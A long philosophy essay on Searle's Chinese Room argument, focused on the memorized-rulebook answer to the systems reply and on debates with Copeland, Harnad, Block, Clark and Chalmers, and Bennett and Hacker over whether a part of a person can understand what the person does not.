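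Müller goes on to argue that nobody can complete the task for a system that only manipulates symbols. He says Searle was too generous, because the man at least understands his instructions, knows that Chinese is a language and wants to learn it. A purely syntactic system has no knowledge or desires, so it is even less likely than the man to attach meanings to its symbols. This is a good reason not to treat the man as a typical computer part, but it is a weaker argument against the whole system. A functionalist thinks that desires, like understanding, depend on how a system is organized, and will not agree that the system has none just because its parts have none.

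Still, Müller's task is reasonable. Someone would have to explain how the Chinese word for "hamburger" comes to mean hamburgers *to the system*. A functionalist might start from the way the rulebook connects that word with the words for ordering, eating and paying, much as a person's idea of a hamburger is connected with other ideas. Searle would reply that these connections only link uninterpreted symbols to one another. A functionalist who doesn't want to add the cameras and limbs of the robot reply has to explain how enough of these connections could amount to knowing what a hamburger is.

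## How is memorizing the rulebook supposed to answer the systems reply?

Searle answers the systems reply in one short paragraph of his 1980 article. He keeps the man, the program and the questions from his original story but removes the ledger, the scratch paper and the room.

### Searle's paragraph

Searle starts by having the man "internalize all of these elements of the system". The man memorizes the rules in the ledger and the Chinese symbols in the data banks, and does the calculations in his head instead of on scratch paper.

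As a result, Searle says, the man "incorporates the entire system", which contains nothing that he does not "encompass". He no longer needs the room, so he can work outdoors. A defender of the systems reply can accept nearly all of this, since so far Searle has only described the new case.

Next, Searle says that the man still understands no Chinese. He gives no argument for this and expects readers to agree, as they did about the original room. He infers that the system doesn't understand Chinese either, "because there isn't anything in the system which isn't in him". He ends by restating the reason, saying that if the man doesn't understand, the system can't, "because the system is just a part of him".

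It isn't obvious how the man and the system are now related. A man might "incorporate" a system by becoming it or by having it as a part. Searle's last sentence favors the second, but many readers have understood him the other way. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, for example, "the man would now be the entire system". When Searle retold the story in 1990, he left out the remark about parts and used the memorizing to illustrate a point about symbols. The paragraph therefore supports three readings:

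- **Identity:** The man and the system are now the same thing, so what he fails to understand, it fails to understand.
- **Containment:** The system is now a part of the man, and no part of him can understand what he doesn't.
- **Nothing added:** Moving the rules and symbols into the man's head gives them no meaning, so they had none to offer when they were on paper.

### Is the man now the system?

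The identity reading gives this argument:

1. After memorizing the rulebook, the man is the system.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. So the system does not understand Chinese.

This argument is valid. If Mark Twain and Samuel Clemens are the same person, anything true of Twain is true of Clemens. The argument also avoids Copeland's complaint that Searle reasons from a part to a whole, because it treats the man and the system as a single thing.

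The problem is step 1. The man speaks English and remembers his childhood, and the system for answering Chinese questions does neither. He existed for decades before he memorized any rules, and if he forgot them all, he would still exist but the system would not. Two things that differ in these ways can't be identical, by the same principle that makes the argument valid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cole and Block both deny that the man becomes the system.

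Searle has a reasonable answer to this. His opponents defined the system as the man, the rulebook, the stored symbols and the notes. If the man now holds all the rest in his memory, the system is simply the man, just as a man together with his left hand is simply the man. On that definition, step 1 looks true, and anyone who insists that the whole system understands Chinese will have to say that the man does.

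A defender of the systems reply therefore has to define the system more carefully. The man's childhood and his cycling played no part in the answers. Another patient reader of English could have taken over the ledger halfway through a conversation without changing the answers. The answers depend on the rule-following and the rules, symbols and notes it uses. If these make up the system, then the system isn't the man, although it is now inside him.

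### Is the system now a part of the man?

Copeland reconstructs Searle's argument in this way. With the premises written out, it becomes:

1. After the man memorizes the rulebook, the system is a part of him.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. If a person does not understand something, no part of that person understands it.
4. So the system does not understand Chinese.

This argument is also valid, and step 1 is more plausible than the claim that the man is the system. It is still a stronger claim than that the system is inside him, since a coin he has swallowed is inside him but isn't part of him. Step 3 is the premise about parts that Copeland rejects, here limited to understanding. He calls the general form, which covers anything a person can't do, the Part-Of principle.

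Memorizing the rulebook reverses the direction of Searle's inference. He originally reasoned from a part, the man in the room, to the whole system. Once the man has memorized the rulebook, the system is part of him, and Searle reasons from the whole to the part. Copeland's story about Bill the cleaner was a counterexample to the original inference, so it doesn't directly apply here. The matching inference would be that since the company has never sold pyjamas to Korea, neither has Bill. This doesn't follow either, because Bill might have a business on the side.

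Searle introduces his conclusion with "a fortiori" ("all the more so"), treating it as obvious that what is true of the man is true of a system inside him. He gives no argument for this Part-Of principle, and if Copeland is right to reject the principle for understanding, the containment reading fails.

### Does moving the rules indoors add any meaning?

In the 1990 version, Searle says one can see why the whole room has no access to the symbols' meanings "by extending the thought experiment". On this reading, the man memorizes the rulebook so that we can check whether Searle has overlooked anything. Someone might suspect that the ledger or the data banks supply something the man lacks, so Searle puts the contents of each into the man's memory. The man now knows every rule and symbol by heart, and he still has no idea which symbol means "hamburger".

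This argument doesn't require the man to be the system or use the Part-Of principle, but it assumes that if the rules and symbols together had any meaning, the man would discover it by memorizing and using them. A defender of the systems reply will say that any meaning is there for the system, not for him. To rule this out, Searle has to rely on his principle about syntax and semantics, which leaves it unclear how much the memorizing contributes.

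### A small program on paper and in the head

A much simpler program makes it easier to see what memorizing changes. Its only rule is to add a stroke to a tally for each shape A and, when shape B arrives, to hand back shape C if the number of strokes is even and shape D if it is odd.

Suppose the people outside are keeping track of a lamp that is initially off. They send in an A whenever someone flicks its switch, and a B to ask whether it is on. They read the reply C as "off" and D as "on". The man doesn't know about the lamp.

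He first works on paper. Seven A's arrive one at a time, and he draws a stroke for each. Then a B arrives. He checks the rule and counts seven strokes, an odd number, so he copies shape D from a sheet of shapes and hands it out. The people outside read it as "on", the correct answer.

Next he memorizes the rule and the shapes, burns the papers and goes outdoors. Seven more A's arrive, with the lamp off again at the start, and he counts silently from one to seven. When the B comes, he recalls the rule, remembers what D looks like and draws it. Every component he used before is still there in some form:

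| Component | On paper | In the head |
|---|---|---|
| The rule | Written on a card | His memory of the rule |
| The tally | Seven strokes on scratch paper | The number seven, which he keeps in mind |
| The stored shapes C and D | Drawings on a sheet | His memory of how they look |
| Whatever carries out the steps | The man, using his eyes and hand to keep the tally | The man, using his attention and memory to keep the tally |
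| The incoming A's and B, and the outgoing D | Slips of paper | Slips of paper, still outside him |

The components also do the same jobs as before. If the wind had blown away his scratch paper after the fifth A, he could not have answered the question, just as he can't answer it now if someone distracts him outdoors at that point and he loses count. In both cases, he no longer has the count. He could lose count while remembering the rule perfectly, or forget what D looks like while knowing that the count is seven.

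Block says that Searle, by having the man memorize the rulebook, tries to destroy the analogy between looking inside the room and looking inside a computer. The CPU is one chip among many in a computer, but anyone who looks inside the room now sees only the man. Block answers that although the other components are "no longer easy to see, they are not gone", because the man has internalized them.

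Block's version of the room has a library of numbered books and a blackboard with a "state" number on it. If the number is 17, the man takes down book 17 and looks up the Chinese symbols that have just arrived. The book and the marks on his scratch pad determine what he writes next, and he may then have to change the number on the blackboard to 193. Once he has memorized everything, he has to remember that he is in state 17, recall what book 17 contained, and change the number in his memory. He also copies things between mental pieces of scratch paper instead of real ones. According to Block, he does the CPU's job while simulating the other components.

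The man must not take shortcuts, though. In the lamp example, he might notice that he can think "odd, even, odd" as the A's arrive instead of counting them. He would give the same answers, but he would be running a different program, one that keeps no tally. Strong AI attributes understanding to whatever runs the right program, so Searle's example works only if the man goes through the same steps in his head as he did on paper.

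If someone asks the man in English whether the lamp is on, he will say "What lamp?", whether he is outdoors or in the room. Memorizing the rule hasn't made him any better qualified to speak for the system. Nobody would claim that this tiny system understands anything about lamps, and Block claims only that *if* the whole system in the room understands Chinese, then so does the system the man now runs in his head. That is enough to show that moving the components inside the man gives us no new reason to deny that the system understands.

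### Harnad's periscope

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who edited the journal that published Searle's article, has given a stronger defense of the memorized-rulebook response. He was not impressed by the manuscript. Harnad (2001) recalls in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2* that he planned to refute Searle, but found the other attempts so poor that he spent his time defending Searle instead.

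Harnad's target is *computationalism*, the view that mental states are just computational states. He thinks more people actually hold this view than hold what Searle called strong AI. Computationalists also say that computational states are *implementation-independent*, meaning that the physical details of whatever runs a program make no difference to which computational states it is in. Harnad thinks this makes their view vulnerable. His argument goes roughly like this:

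1. If understanding Chinese is just a matter of running the right program, then everything that runs this program understands Chinese.
2. The man who has memorized the rulebook runs this program, and he is all there is to the system that runs it.
3. So if understanding Chinese is just a matter of running the right program, the man understands Chinese.
4. If the man understood Chinese, he would be conscious of it and could tell us.
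5. He tells us, truthfully, that he doesn't understand it.
6. So understanding Chinese is not just a matter of running the right program.

Harnad calls this "Searle's Periscope". Normally we can't check directly whether something else has a mind, because we would have to become that thing. But if a computer has a mind only because of its computational state, a person can get into the same state and find out whether it produces any understanding.

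Memorizing the rulebook is essential because the man in the original room could report only on one component of the system. Harnad regrets that Searle told the story with a room, because this "opened the door to the Systems Reply". In Harnad's view, once the man has memorized everything, nothing else remains that might have the understanding he lacks. This is better than simply asserting the Part-Of principle, because Harnad gives a reason for looking at the man in particular. Computationalism itself implies that any implementation is as good as any other, and the man seems to be one.

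Harnad draws a more modest conclusion than Searle. He thinks the argument shows that understanding can't be *only* computation, but he allows that computation may be part of it. He also doesn't think the argument works against a machine that depends partly on something other than computation, such as sensors that connect its symbols to the world, because the man could not be the whole of that machine and so could not report on all of it.

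### Does the man really run the program?

One way to resist Harnad is to reject step 2 and deny that the man runs the program. The computer scientist Patrick Hayes did this in an electronic debate, which Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) published as *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*. Hayes compared the man to a programmer who checks code by working through it with pencil and paper, pretending to be the computer. Code *causes* a real computer to act as it does, whereas the man chooses to follow the rules and can stop whenever he likes. Hayes concluded that the man is simulating a computer that runs the program, and that his failure to understand Chinese is therefore irrelevant.

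The others were not persuaded. Donald Perlis, another computer scientist, pointed out that a computer can also put one program aside and work on another, and nobody says the first program wasn't really running. Block said that deciding to obey a set of rules is one way to become a mechanism that follows them. Harnad imagined an abacus with a single bead that moves only once, and asked what difference it makes whether a machine or a person's finger moves it. Hayes replied that it makes a great difference, because an account of the mind can't take for granted a person who already reads, understands and decides.

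Hayes is right that a theory can't explain understanding by putting someone who understands inside the machine. But Searle uses the man to test the theory, and computationalists usually say that anything can run the program if it goes through the right steps. Hayes's objection also doesn't help a defender of the systems reply. If no program is running when a man follows the rules, then none was running in the original room either, and there is no reason to think the system understood Chinese.

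### Being an implementation and containing one

A better objection is to accept that the program is running and ask what is running it. McCarthy compares the man who has memorized the rules to a computer running an interpreter, a program that carries out the instructions of another program. Computers run interpreters all the time, and what is true of the interpreted program is often false of the computer.

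For example, a modern laptop can run an emulator, a program that imitates an older computer. The imitated computer may have only 64 kilobytes of memory, so it can run out while the laptop still has gigabytes to spare. If someone runs the same emulator on a different laptop, the imitated computer will run out of memory at the same point. So this property carries over from one implementation to another, as Harnad says computational properties should, but it belongs to the imitated computer and not to the laptop as a whole.

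The same distinction applies to the man. Saying that he "runs the program" may mean that he *is* the thing whose states follow the program's steps, or that he *contains* such a thing and keeps it going. If he only contains it, computationalism implies that something in him understands Chinese but not that he does, so step 3 doesn't follow. To reach step 3, Harnad needs the man to be "all there was to the system", which is the first reading.

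Perlis made a similar reply in the debate with Hayes and colleagues. He thought a computationalist would expect a mind to arise at a higher level than the steps that produce it, and that Searle had put himself at the lower level, where he would not share in that mind's thoughts. His example resembles Turing's paper machine for chess, except that the rules mention only patterns of dots and motor commands. The chess might be brilliant, although the person following the rules isn't playing it in any interesting sense. Harnad denied that anyone would be playing chess. He thought there would only be symbols that an observer could interpret as chess, and that the man's "virtual" understanding was likewise only an interpretation.

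Harnad may be right about that, but the man's report can't settle it. The man can tell us what he himself understands, but he can't tell any better than we can whether a system inside him understands anything, even though he carries out every step. In his version of the argument in the debate, Harnad also asks whether anyone or anything else in Searle would understand Chinese. He answers no, and admits that this is a judgment of plausibility and not a proof.

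Harnad thinks plausibility is enough, since we can't prove that a stone doesn't understand Chinese either. He regards the extra understander in the man as an ad hoc invention to save computationalism from the evidence. Perlis answered that computationalism predicted this understander from the start, so finding it implausible is no different from finding computationalism implausible. Perlis seems right that it isn't ad hoc. But he also said he was only showing a gap in Searle's case and had no proof of computationalism, so Harnad can still ask what evidence there is for the extra understander.

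Someone could also reject step 4 and say that the man understands Chinese *unconsciously*. Harnad admits that Searle has no defense against changing the meaning of "understanding" in this way, because the argument depends on understanding being something we can be conscious of. But he doesn't think Searle needs one. We may be willing to say that a man unconsciously knows a phone number if he can't recall it but his fingers can still dial it. It is much harder to say that someone unconsciously understands Chinese if he exchanges letters in it for a lifetime without knowing what they are about. This seems right about the man, since understanding a language normally includes knowing what one is saying, but it doesn't rule out a system in him that is conscious of what the letters mean when he isn't.

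### If a notebook can be part of a mind

All of this assumes that it matters whether the rulebook is inside or outside the man. In *The Extended Mind*, Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998) argue that the mind can extend beyond the skin and skull. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and always carries a notebook in which he writes down what he needs to remember. When he wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address, while Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto already believed that the museum was at that address before he looked it up. The information was simply "beyond the skin", a phrase quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Notebook*.

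They say something similar about thinking itself. In the philosopher Brie Gertler's summary, a calculator that someone always keeps clipped to her and regularly uses may be part of her cognitive processing system. The man's rulebook might then count as part of his mind even while it is on paper.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Searle's response resembles Otto's case in reverse. If Otto can regain an ability by moving information from his head into a notebook, Searle should gain whatever abilities the room has by memorizing its notebooks. He does this and still doesn't understand Chinese, so the room never understood it either.

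This comparison supports Searle less than it seems to. If location makes no difference, memorizing the rulebook can't take away any understanding the system had when the rules were on paper. It also doesn't follow that the man gains that understanding, because for Clark and Chalmers what matters is how a person uses the information. Otto's notebook counts as part of his memory because he can read it and act on it, as he does when he uses an entry to get to the museum.

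Suppose the rulebook's stored symbols also include the museum's address, in Chinese. If someone asks in Chinese where the museum is, the man will produce the right answer. But if he wants to visit the museum himself, the entry is useless to him, because he can't tell that it is an address. If he memorizes the entry, he will remember what the symbols look like, but he still won't have acquired a belief about where the museum is. By the standard that makes the notebook part of Otto's memory, the entry isn't one of the man's beliefs, whether it is in a ledger or in his head. It affects only the answers to Chinese questions, so if it is anyone's belief, it belongs to whatever is answering them.

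Even in Otto's case, philosophers disagree about whose belief it is. In *Does Functionalism Entail Extended Mind?*, Kengo Miyazono (2016) describes an objection, which he names the systems reply after the reply to Searle, that the belief about the museum belongs to the system made up of Otto and his notebook, and not to Otto himself. This is harder to accept than the claim that the room understands Chinese and the man doesn't, because the belief guides Otto's own walk to the museum and he can tell us what it is about. The man can't say what any of the Chinese is about, and none of it guides anything he does for himself. So if memorizing the rulebook results in something in his head that understands Chinese, it is probably something other than him.

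## If a person does not understand something, can a part of that person understand it?

On the containment reading, Searle argues that because the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system doesn't either. This inference relies on the Part-Of principle: if a person can't do something, no part of that person can. Equivalently, if some part of a person can do something, so can the person.

Taken literally, the principle is easy to refute. A grown man can't fit through a letterbox, but his hand can. Such examples do little to weaken Searle's response, because fitting through a letterbox has nothing to do with the mind. A more serious counterexample would be a task that people normally use their minds for, and that part of a person can do even though the person can't.

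### The captive in the cellar

Copeland imagines AI researchers who believe that the best way to build a superhuman intelligence is to run programs on human brain tissue. They kidnap a man, wire his skull to a keyboard and a screen, and imprint a program on a small area of his cortex, the outer layer of the brain. They don't remove or damage any tissue, and the cortex has so much spare capacity that the man keeps all his own abilities.

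The program proves theorems of tense logic, which deals with statements about what was or will be the case. One theorem says that if something is true now, it will always be the case that it was once true. In symbols, this is p → GPp, where G means "it will always be the case that" and P means "it was once the case that". The researchers type in formulas, and the program works very well. The captive stares at the screen without understanding any of it. He can't prove the formulas, but a part of him can.

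According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copeland also compared an understander inside Searle's head, in a 2002 paper, to the modules in our brains that solve tensor equations, an advanced kind of mathematics, and so enable us to catch cricket balls. A fielder who knows no mathematics can catch a ball, so if Copeland is right about the modules, part of a person can solve equations that the person can't.

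The cricket example doesn't involve a kidnapping, but perhaps nothing in the fielder's brain solves equations, and the equations merely describe what his brain does. A planet, for instance, moves as the equations for its orbit predict without solving them. This objection doesn't apply to the captive, because the area of his cortex takes in formulas and produces proofs that a logician could check.

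Damper calls the kidnapping scenario "totally implausible" and shares Harnad's low opinion of such inventions. But a principle about every person and every task has to hold in implausible cases too, and Searle's own example of a man who has memorized an entire program for Chinese conversation is hardly more realistic.

An important difference between the two cases is that the captive does nothing, while Searle's man deliberately carries out every step. Suppose the researchers release the captive and have him memorize the program instead, so that he writes out the proofs himself. We would then naturally say that he can prove the theorems, even if he doesn't know what they mean. So carrying out the steps oneself does seem to matter for proving theorems. Searle and his critics disagree about whether it matters in the same way for understanding.

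### Can Searle ignore what the captive says?

Searle could try to save the general principle by insisting that the captive *can* prove theorems of tense logic, since a part of him can. The captive would deny this, and Searle would have to give that denial no weight. But Searle relies on a similar denial when the man in the Chinese Room says that he doesn't understand the symbols.

Copeland calls this reliance the Incorrigibility Thesis. A statement is incorrigible if nothing could show it to be mistaken, and the thesis treats the man's denial as settling whether he understands Chinese. Copeland thinks Searle has given no more support for this thesis than for the Part-Of principle, and that he can't keep both:

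- If the captive's denial settles the matter, then he can't prove the theorems although a part of him can, so the Part-Of principle is false.
- If the captive's denial doesn't settle the matter, then neither does the man's denial that he understands Chinese, and Searle loses a premise that he needs.

Searle probably did not accept the Incorrigibility Thesis. He called it a plain fact that he understands no Chinese, but in his 1980 reply to his critics he also said that this fact, like any other empirical fact, could turn out to be false. To show that it was false, someone would at least have to establish that he unconsciously knew what many Chinese expressions meant.

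Searle doesn't have to treat the man's denial that he understands Chinese as infallible, because the man's behavior would also support it. If someone showed the man a hamburger, he couldn't pick out the Chinese word for it, and he would walk straight through a door marked "danger" in Chinese.

This makes Searle's claim about the man more secure, but it doesn't rescue the Part-Of principle. If someone unplugs the captive's wires and hands him a formula, a pencil and some paper, he can't begin a proof. So the same sort of evidence that shows the man doesn't understand Chinese also shows that the captive can't prove theorems. The principle is false, and we don't need the Incorrigibility Thesis to show it.

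### Could the principle still hold for understanding?

Searle's best option is to give up the general principle and keep only the narrower one he needs, that if a person doesn't *understand* something, no part of that person understands it. The captive example doesn't refute it. Searle would say that computers can prove theorems without understanding them, and he could say the same about the area of the captive's cortex.

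Copeland doesn't find this approach promising. He thinks the principle fails for any activity that a subsystem of a person can do with its output going directly to the outside world. If the researchers could get the captive's liver to emulate a brain, with its own inputs and outputs, he thinks there would be counterexamples for every form of cognition. But this assumes that an emulated brain would think and understand. Searle denies that running a program is enough for that, so the example won't persuade him.

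An example with living tissue is harder for Searle to reject. Suppose surgeons grow a second, complete human brain inside the captive's body. His blood supplies it, but no nerves connect it to his own brain. They link it to cameras, microphones and a speaker, and it learns Chinese. Searle thinks brains produce understanding through their causal powers, so he should agree that something in the captive's body now understands Chinese, even though the captive himself still doesn't. If the new brain is part of him, as a transplanted kidney is part of the person who receives it, then the narrower principle is false as well.

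Searle might say that the new brain belongs to someone else who happens to share the captive's body. But a defender of the systems reply could say the same about whatever understands Chinese in the man who has memorized the rulebook. The example shows only that the captive's failure to understand something doesn't rule out understanding elsewhere inside him, not that a program could produce understanding.

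Searle also can't defend the narrower principle by saying that understanding never belongs to parts of people. In a passage that Copeland quotes, he writes, "I find nothing at all odd about saying that my brain understands English." He was answering Dennett, who had said that he understands English but his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach and digestive tract don't. (In The New York Review of Books, Dennett asked whether Searle's stomach also eats pizza.)

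Searle's remark is consistent with the Part-Of principle, because he and his brain both understand English. But once he allows that a part can understand, he has to explain why a part can never understand something the person doesn't.

The pizza example suggests an explanation. If a person's stomach digests something, the person digests it, and perhaps understanding passes from part to person in the same way. But we say that the person digests it partly because the stomach feeds the rest of the body. Suppose someone has a second stomach that drains into a bag. That stomach might digest a meal, but it would be odd to say that the person had digested it, since he got nothing from it. The memorized system is cut off from the man in a similar way, because it produces answers about hamburgers for people outside but he can't use any of them to order lunch.

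### Do only whole people understand?

The neuroscientist M. R. Bennett and the philosopher P. M. S. Hacker hold a view that would rule out any part of a person understanding something. According to a review of their 2003 book *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, they object to neuroscientists who say that the brain believes, interprets, knows or makes decisions. They call this the "mereological fallacy", from mereology, the study of parts and wholes, because it describes a part of an animal in terms that make sense only for the whole animal. In their view, such claims are meaningless rather than false.

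Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, compare this to saying that an aeroplane's engines fly. The aeroplane flies, though it couldn't do so without its engines. Similarly, a student couldn't wake up and notice what the lecturer is saying without her brain, but her brain doesn't notice anything. They make an exception for some sensations, since a leg can hurt and a head can itch, but not for knowledge, because they think knowing something is an ability that an animal shows in what it does.

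If they are right, no part of the man understands Chinese, which is what Searle wants to conclude. But this doesn't help his argument much, because no part of a native Chinese speaker would understand Chinese either. The conclusion would be true of any part of anyone, so it doesn't depend on the man's ignorance of Chinese, and having him memorize the rulebook adds no support for it.

The view also counts against Searle's claim that his brain understands English. Bennett and Hacker criticize him for saying that consciousness is a property of the brain. Searle can't use their view to deny that a part of the man understands Chinese without giving up his own claims about the brain.

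Searle objected that the brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person, so the fallacy Bennett and Hacker describe has nothing to do with parts and wholes. They call this a red herring, since a human brain is as much a part of a human being as a dog's brain is part of a dog. The objection also causes trouble for Searle's own argument. If the man's brain isn't part of him, it is hard to see why Searle should call a system that exists only as patterns in that brain "just a part of him". The Part-Of principle wouldn't apply to a system that was merely in his body.

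Bennett and Hacker's view would also rule out the original systems reply, though for a different reason. They say that describing a computer as remembering or calculating is only a casual way of talking, and is mistaken if meant literally. The mistake isn't a mereological fallacy, because a computer isn't a part of an animal. They call it "doubly mistaken" to say that the brain is a computer and therefore thinks, and they would presumably say the same about a program for Chinese in the man's head.

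Dennett accepts that it is a mistake to attribute full-fledged beliefs to parts of the brain, but he thinks these parts can "sort of" believe things. A young child can sort of believe that her father is a doctor before she knows much about what doctors do, and in Dennett's view part of a brain can sort of believe that there is an open door ahead. According to BioCentre's *Neuroscience and Philosophy* (2008), his reason is that neuroscience has discovered brain activities very like a person's thinking and deciding. He regards it as progress that we can now extend those words to these activities.

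Bennett and Hacker reply that the child can say that her father is a doctor, and can point to his office when someone asks where the doctor is. A part of a brain can't do either of these things. They joke that a brain sort of believes things only in the sense that it is sort of an ocean, since both have waves.

This reply works better against a claim about some area of the cortex than against a claim about the system for answering Chinese questions. That system does answer questions, and if someone asks in Chinese where the doctor is, the answer will be good. Bennett and Hacker would say that the man writes the answer and is the only one there who could mean anything by it. But he doesn't mean anything by it, so on their view nobody does. A defender of the systems reply will find this hard to believe after a long and sensible conversation, although Searle wouldn't.

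*The Nonsense View*, a book chapter on the dispute, also argues that Bennett and Hacker's criticism fails by its own standards and that neuroscientists who know about it don't accept it. Bennett and Hacker themselves allow that we could adopt a convention of calling a brain conscious when its owner is, though they see no point in it. Current usage is therefore a reason to be careful about saying that part of a person understands something. But it seems too weak to prove that no part ever could, since people also had to learn what brains do before they could decide how to describe it.

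### Blindsight

The examples so far have been imaginary, but *blindsight* is a real condition. Patients with it have damage to the primary visual cortex, which processes signals from the eyes. They report no awareness of objects in the affected part of their visual field, yet they can detect, locate, and distinguish some of them.

In *Copeland on Searle*, a student essay, Braswell uses blindsight to argue against the Part-Of principle. He describes an experiment in which researchers put obstacles such as trash cans and filing cabinets in a hallway and told a patient to walk to the other end. (Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported a well-known experiment of this kind in 2008.) The patient steered around the obstacles easily, although he wasn't aware of them. Braswell says the patient seemed confused when asked why he hadn't walked in a straight line, and couldn't answer. Braswell concludes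 that the patient didn't understand that there were obstacles in his way, but that his visual system did.

This depends on a very broad definition of understanding. Braswell says understanding arises whenever we connect information with a goal so that the information helps achieve it. A robot vacuum cleaner does this when it avoids the legs of a chair, but few people would say it understands furniture. Searle could fairly treat it like the thermostat, as a device we describe in mental terms only for convenience.

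It also isn't clear that the patient's visual system did something the patient didn't, since the patient himself avoided the filing cabinet. Bennett and Hacker similarly say of ordinary vision that the animal, not its brain, leaps out of a predator's way. On this description, the patient detected the obstacles in the hallway without knowing that he had. The case is then evidence that people can be wrong about what they perceive, which is a reason not to treat their denials as final, but it isn't evidence that a part of a person can understand something the whole person doesn't.

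Braswell's other example has the same weakness. The patient H.M., who had severe amnesia, learned to trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, and improved over several sessions he couldn't remember. He didn't know he had learned the skill, but it was still his, and no part of his brain could trace the star without him.

Researchers also disagree about whether blindsight patients have any visual experience. Some have argued that the patients see faintly or in an unusual way and are reluctant to call it seeing. If the man in the hallway was weakly aware of the obstacles, we would learn even less from his case about whether an unconscious part of a person can understand something.

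Blindsight shows that the brain can process information and guide complicated behavior without the person being able to report it, which makes it less strange to suppose that a system in the man's head could do its work without his knowing what the work is about. But understanding a story takes more than avoiding obstacles. A reader who understands that an angry customer left a burned hamburger uneaten can also explain why, or say what might have happened if the cook had been more careful. To refute the narrower principle with a real case, we would need a patient with some part that showed this kind of comprehension while the patient sincerely and correctly denied having it.

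### What Searle can keep without the principle

If the Part-Of principle fails for understanding, the containment argument fails with it. Searle could still treat the principle as a rule of thumb, but the man's ignorance would then be only very weak evidence that nothing in him understands Chinese. In a healthy brain, if some part has worked out what a sentence means, the person usually knows too, because the brain's parts share so much information. Searle's example removes most of this sharing, so we should expect the man to know nothing about the hamburgers whether or not the system understands the story.

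Searle's memorized-rulebook response still makes a good case that the man wouldn't understand Chinese even if he had the whole program in his head. This rules out one defense of strong AI, that he fails to understand Chinese only because the rules are in a ledger. Anyone who still believes that the program produces understanding has to attribute it to something other than the man, even when nothing is left outside him except the slips of paper that carry questions and answers.

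The example of the captive doesn't help with that, because we can tell only by checking the proofs that part of him proves theorems. Anyone who reads Chinese can check the system's answers in the same way, but they can't tell from a good answer whether anything understood the question.

Harnad's argument is also unaffected, since it depends on the claim that the man himself runs the program and not on the Part-Of principle.

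## Could one head hold both an English speaker and a separate understander of Chinese?

Right after having the man memorize the rulebook, Searle considers a version of the systems reply in which the man contains two subsystems. One understands English, the other understands Chinese, and they "have little to do with each other". If that is possible, the man can be right that he doesn't know Chinese while something else in his head knows it.

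Searle states the proposal in a weak form. In his version, its supporters admit that the man doesn't understand Chinese as a native speaker does, since he has no idea that the story is about restaurants and hamburgers, but they say that the man "as formal symbol manipulation system" does understand it. This makes it sound as if one man both does and doesn't understand, depending on how we describe him. A defender of the systems reply would do better to say that one head contains two understanders, the man and another who understands Chinese in the same full sense in which the man understands English.

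Searle runs three objections together:

1. The two subsystems are not even remotely alike. The English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle-squiggle" is followed by "squoggle-squoggle".
2. Dividing the man into subsystems doesn't help, because the subsystems are no better off than he was.
3. The Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English subsystem, a part that handles meaningless symbols according to English rules.

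### Who knows only squiggles?

In the hamburger contrast, the most vivid of these, Searle says that the English subsystem knows the stories are about restaurants, knows that someone is asking it questions, and draws inferences from the story to answer them. He says the Chinese subsystem knows only that symbols come in at one end, something manipulates them according to "rules written in English", and other symbols go out at the other end.

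But the man is the one who knows these things. He can read the rules and see that they are in English. If there is a separate understander of Chinese in his head, it has no reason to know that the rules exist, just as most English speakers through history knew nothing about the neurons that let them speak. Searle seems to have presented what the man knows about the Chinese subsystem as what the subsystem itself knows.

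We would have to ask the subsystem in Chinese to find out what it knows about hamburgers, and its answer would presumably mention beef and buns. Searle would say that this answer is only more squiggles. He may be right, but he would be assuming his principle that handling symbols never produces meaning, so the contrast doesn't independently support that principle.

In *Searle's Inside Man*, the pseudonymous blogger Zinbiel illustrates the same problem by giving the room two slots, one for English and one for Chinese. Someone posts a question in English, asking the man whether he knows what the conversation has been about. His own brain produces the answer without using the Chinese rules. When the same question is posted in Chinese, he applies the rules, and the reply is "Of course I know." So the Chinese program plays no part in the man's judgment that he understands nothing. If he memorizes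 the rulebook, both processes take place in his brain, but they remain separate.

We would get the same two answers, though, whether there were two understanders or only one and a very good program.

Searle rightly says that the system in him that understands English has "a great deal more" than the one that processes Chinese. The English speaker has seen, smelled and eaten hamburgers, while the program in the original example has only a script about restaurants. But a person who has only read about hamburgers also has less than someone who has eaten one, and she can still follow a story about them. To show that the Chinese subsystem understands nothing, Searle also has to show that understanding requires what it lacks.

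### Are the subsystems any better off than the man?

Searle next objects that a person could have the right input, output and program without understanding, "hence the set of systems that go to make up a person" could too. This inference from the person to the person's parts relies again on the Part-Of principle, which is no better supported here than it was before.

On a more modest reading, the objection is that positing a subsystem doesn't explain how following rules for squiggles could produce an understanding of Chinese, because the subsystem has only the same rules and symbols that the man had. Searle is right about this. But the proposal was meant only to show that the man's ignorance is compatible with understanding somewhere in his head, and it can do that without explaining how the understanding arises.

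### Is the Chinese subsystem a part of the English one?

In his last objection, Searle points out that the two subsystems are not equal, which his critics must address. The English speaker deliberately carries out every step of the Chinese subsystem's processing, and if he lost his English he could no longer follow the rules. The Chinese subsystem may therefore seem to be only one of the English speaker's activities, like doing long division or knitting from a pattern.

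Calling the Chinese subsystem a part of the English one doesn't settle whether it understands Chinese, though, since a part could understand Chinese even if the whole doesn't. The description is also slightly odd, because the English subsystem, as Searle has just presented it, is what understands stories about hamburgers told in English, and the Chinese rules contribute nothing to that. The Chinese subsystem *depends on* the English one, which is different from being part of it. Searle's critics can accept the dependence and ask what follows from it.

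### Block's nine-to-five job

Block accepts that one head could hold both, and says the man's body "houses two genuinely distinct intelligent systems". In his view, the man is an English system that *implements* a Chinese system. The man is aware of the English system's thoughts, such as those about following an instruction or consulting his memorized library. By following the instructions, he also keeps the Chinese system running, but he isn't aware of its thoughts, which are in Chinese.

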